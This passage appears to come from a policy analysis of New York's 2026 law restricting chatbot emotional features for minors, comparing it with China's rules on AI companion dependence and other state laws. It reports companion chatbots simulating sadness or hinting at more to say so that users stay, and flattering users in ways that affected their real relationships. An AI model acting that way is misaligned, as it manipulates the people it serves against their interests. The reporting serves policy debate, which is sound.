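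Legislators had a plausible reason to restrict memory, since an assistant that brings up what a user confided yesterday can seem like a friend, but the evidence that the restriction helps is weak. In Kirk's month-long trial, giving models a real memory of earlier conversations did little to increase attachment. The participants were adults, so children may respond differently, but the peanut example shows that forgetting has drawbacks too.

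### Age checks and penalties

Under the law, a user is a covered minor if the operator has "actual knowledge" that the user is under 18. A company can't avoid the restrictions by not asking, because it may provide the listed features only if the user isn't a covered minor and it has used a permitted method to establish this. Fox Rothschild, a law firm, concludes that the law effectively requires companies to check ages despite its "actual knowledge" wording.

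Until detailed regulations apply, an operator must use a reasonable method of checking users' ages that guards against evasion. It can accept a user's claim to be under 18, but not a claim to be an adult. It must offer more than one method, including one that either doesn't depend on government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. It must delete the age data immediately after the check unless another law requires keeping it.

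Companies can therefore either check ages or remove the listed features for everyone in New York. An adult who declines the check gets the version meant for children. This resembles a neutral default with an opt-in, except that users must prove their age to opt in. Someone who dislikes scripted empathy could refuse the check to turn it off, but they would also lose other features, such as the assistant's memory of their allergies and its opinion of their essay.

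Only the attorney general can enforce the law. A court can impose civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation and order a company to stop, repay money, give up profits, and destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. The law has no rule for counting violations. For 1,000 forbidden replies, the maximum penalty would be $25 million if a court counted each reply separately, or $25,000 if it treated them all as one faulty feature.

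It is also unclear whether a single stray sentence would break the law. The law covers "design features", which suggests something a company built or at least tolerated, but it applies if a feature produces a forbidden reply "at any point" in a conversation. This matters because a language model's replies vary, and no developer can guarantee that its model will never tell a teenager "I'm proud of you".

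### Why legislators acted

The bill's sponsor, State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, wrote it with Attorney General Letitia James's office and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media. In her memo, as Brinsa describes it, she objects to chatbots that simulate sadness when young users abandon them, so that guilt keeps the users talking. The companion apps that De Freitas and colleagues tested did much the same to adults who were leaving. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*, the Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, cited Adam Raine's death and argued that legislators could no longer tell New York parents that they weren't taking children's safety seriously. The Assembly passed the bill unanimously.

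Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) explains why supporters wanted to cover general assistants. Teenagers may start with homework and move on to personal matters, when they are more likely to take the replies as a trusted friend's advice. The group says "emotional mirroring, persistent validation, and constant availability" speed up attachment. In its survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, 72% had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month.

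Popular AI (2026) notes in *New York's AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* that the survey measured use and can't show what caused any harm. Kirk's trial supports the group's claim about attachment, but it found no average harm to emotional health and didn't include children. Legislators acted mainly on individual tragedies and a reasonable belief that children are more vulnerable than adults. These reasons may justify caution, but they don't show that each of the twelve restrictions is needed.

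### Objections to regulating tone

Vagueness is the most common complaint. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, in ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), questions "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, asked Hochul to veto the bill partly because businesses couldn't tell in advance whether they complied. Its letter quotes some wording that legislators had already dropped, but the complaint still applies to flattery. CCIA also warned that the rule against encouraging users to "self-isolate" could forbid basic public health advice. A literal reading would allow a court to punish a company whose assistant told a child with flu to stay at home, though a court probably wouldn't.

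The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo from a New York employers' group on an earlier version of the bill, argued that restricting tutoring tools would hurt students from poorer households most, because some use AI in place of a private tutor. It gave the example "I think you did a great job on that answer". The final law still has no exemption for education. A program that can discuss only algebra might count as "technical assistance", but ChatGPT wouldn't, even when students use it for homework. CCIA also worries about special-education tools that use emotional engagement to motivate pupils.

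Rewording can solve some of this. A tutor can tell a pupil exactly what they got right, which is probably more useful than "great job". Personalisation is harder to replace, because a tutor that can't use yesterday's mention of dyslexia has to be told again each day.

Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, argues that the vague wording raises free-speech concerns under the First Amendment. Several clauses apply to particular sentences, and a company that can't tell which sentences are lawful will probably remove too many. New York could answer that it is regulating the design of a product for children. That answer is fairly convincing when a chatbot claims to be alive, because the claim is false. It is weaker for clause (c), which restricts opinions even when a 17-year-old has asked for one.

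The fourth objection is that adults may have to give companies evidence of their age to keep features they already have. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, opposes checking every user and prefers a "child flag", a device setting that parents turn on to tell apps that the user is underage. This would spare most adults the check but wouldn't protect children whose parents never turn it on. Ambrose also tells policymakers not to "scapegoat sycophancy", but Cheng's experiments suggest that sycophancy deserves some of the blame, since one flattering conversation made adults less willing to repair a real relationship.

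### China's rules on dependence

China's internet regulator and four other agencies issued the Interim Measures on 10 April 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they cover services that imitate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating to provide "ongoing emotional interaction". They exclude services without such interaction, such as customer service, question-answering, work assistants, education and scientific research. The kind of AI tutor that New York's employers worry about would therefore normally fall outside the Chinese rules.

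The exclusion is less clear for an assistant that does several jobs. A work assistant that a lonely user starts confiding in every night stays exempt if the test is its official purpose, but could become a regulated service, without any change to the product, if the test is its behaviour. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* reports that the rules leave much of this judgement to companies.

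Covered services may not cater to users excessively, induce emotional dependence or damage users' real relationships. They also may not use emotional manipulation to push people into decisions against their own interests. These prohibitions apply to users of all ages. Children get further protection, including a ban on virtual partners and family members, and a service needs a guardian's consent before offering other emotional interaction to a child under 14.

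The Chinese rules prohibit designs that use comforting phrases to make people dependent, but not the phrases themselves. A companion app could tell an adult "I'm proud of you" once without an obvious breach. This approach fits the evidence on attachment better than a sentence-by-sentence test, because dependence develops over weeks, but it is also harder to enforce. Companies must submit safety assessments before launch and again when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, but Just Security notes that the assessment has no separate category for emotional dependence.

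Under China's rules, a service that detects signs of excessive dependence must remind the user that the replies come from AI. It must also display a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins ties the two-hour reminder to signs of dependence, while Just Security describes it as applying to everyone. If a user shows extreme emotions, the service must produce calming content and encourage them to seek help. Roughly the same soothing language annoyed many GPT-5.2 users when they were calm.

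China also has the clearer rule about goodbyes. A service must offer an easy way to leave, stop promptly when the user asks, and not obstruct them by continuing the conversation. That should cover both pleading and hinting that the companion has one more thing to say, the tactic that kept people longest in De Freitas's experiment. New York's law would probably stop a companion from pleading with a minor, because pleading is an emotional appeal. No clause in that law clearly covers the hint, which expresses no feeling and needn't override any safety guardrail.

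Fines reach 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) for serious breaches or for refusing to correct a problem, and 200,000 yuan if the breach harms someone's life or health. Large companies could easily afford these fines, but regulators can also order a service to close.

The companies behind Doubao and Qwen, China's two largest consumer AI apps, complied by simply removing the personas that users had created, about ten days after announcing the change. Tencent had already done the same with Yuanbao. Some users mourned companions they had modelled on dead relatives, while some parents were relieved. Users felt the same kind of loss after the Replika and GPT-5 updates, but this time a rule against dependence prompted it. ByteDance, which runs Doubao, directed users to its separate companion app, Maoxiang. The companies left their general assistants' other features alone, so the rules have given them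 little reason to remove phrases like "I hear you" from those assistants.

### Other state laws

Most American state laws on companion chatbots regulate disclosure and safety more than tone. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, compared twelve of them before Hochul signed S9051B. Those in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Iowa, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. All twelve require chatbots to disclose that they are AI and to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts. Ten add protections for minors, usually by requiring "reasonable measures" against harms such as emotional manipulation. Connecticut instead forbids offering minors a companion bot that is foreseeably capable of certain harmful interactions. California went further in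 September 2026 with a law requiring risk assessments and independent audits. New York's new law is unusual because it bars specific conversational features outright, including unsolicited emotional questions, which the state's 2025 law treated as a defining trait of AI companions.

### A right to switch it off

China's rules give users the right to leave, but not the right to keep using an assistant without being consoled. New York's law bars some phrases for minors and users whose age hasn't been checked, but adults who pass the age check have no legal right to refuse them. Tobey and colleagues describe no such right in the twelve earlier laws either. Adults who want less sympathy depend on whatever settings a company offers.

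A legislature could create the right by adapting clause (e) to require that general assistants let any user turn off remarks about the user's emotions that go beyond a direct response, except when there are signs of danger. Nobody would have to prove their age, because the setting would be available to everyone. The free-speech objection would be weaker, since each user would decide whether to hear the remarks. The law would also need to require companies to tell users about the setting.
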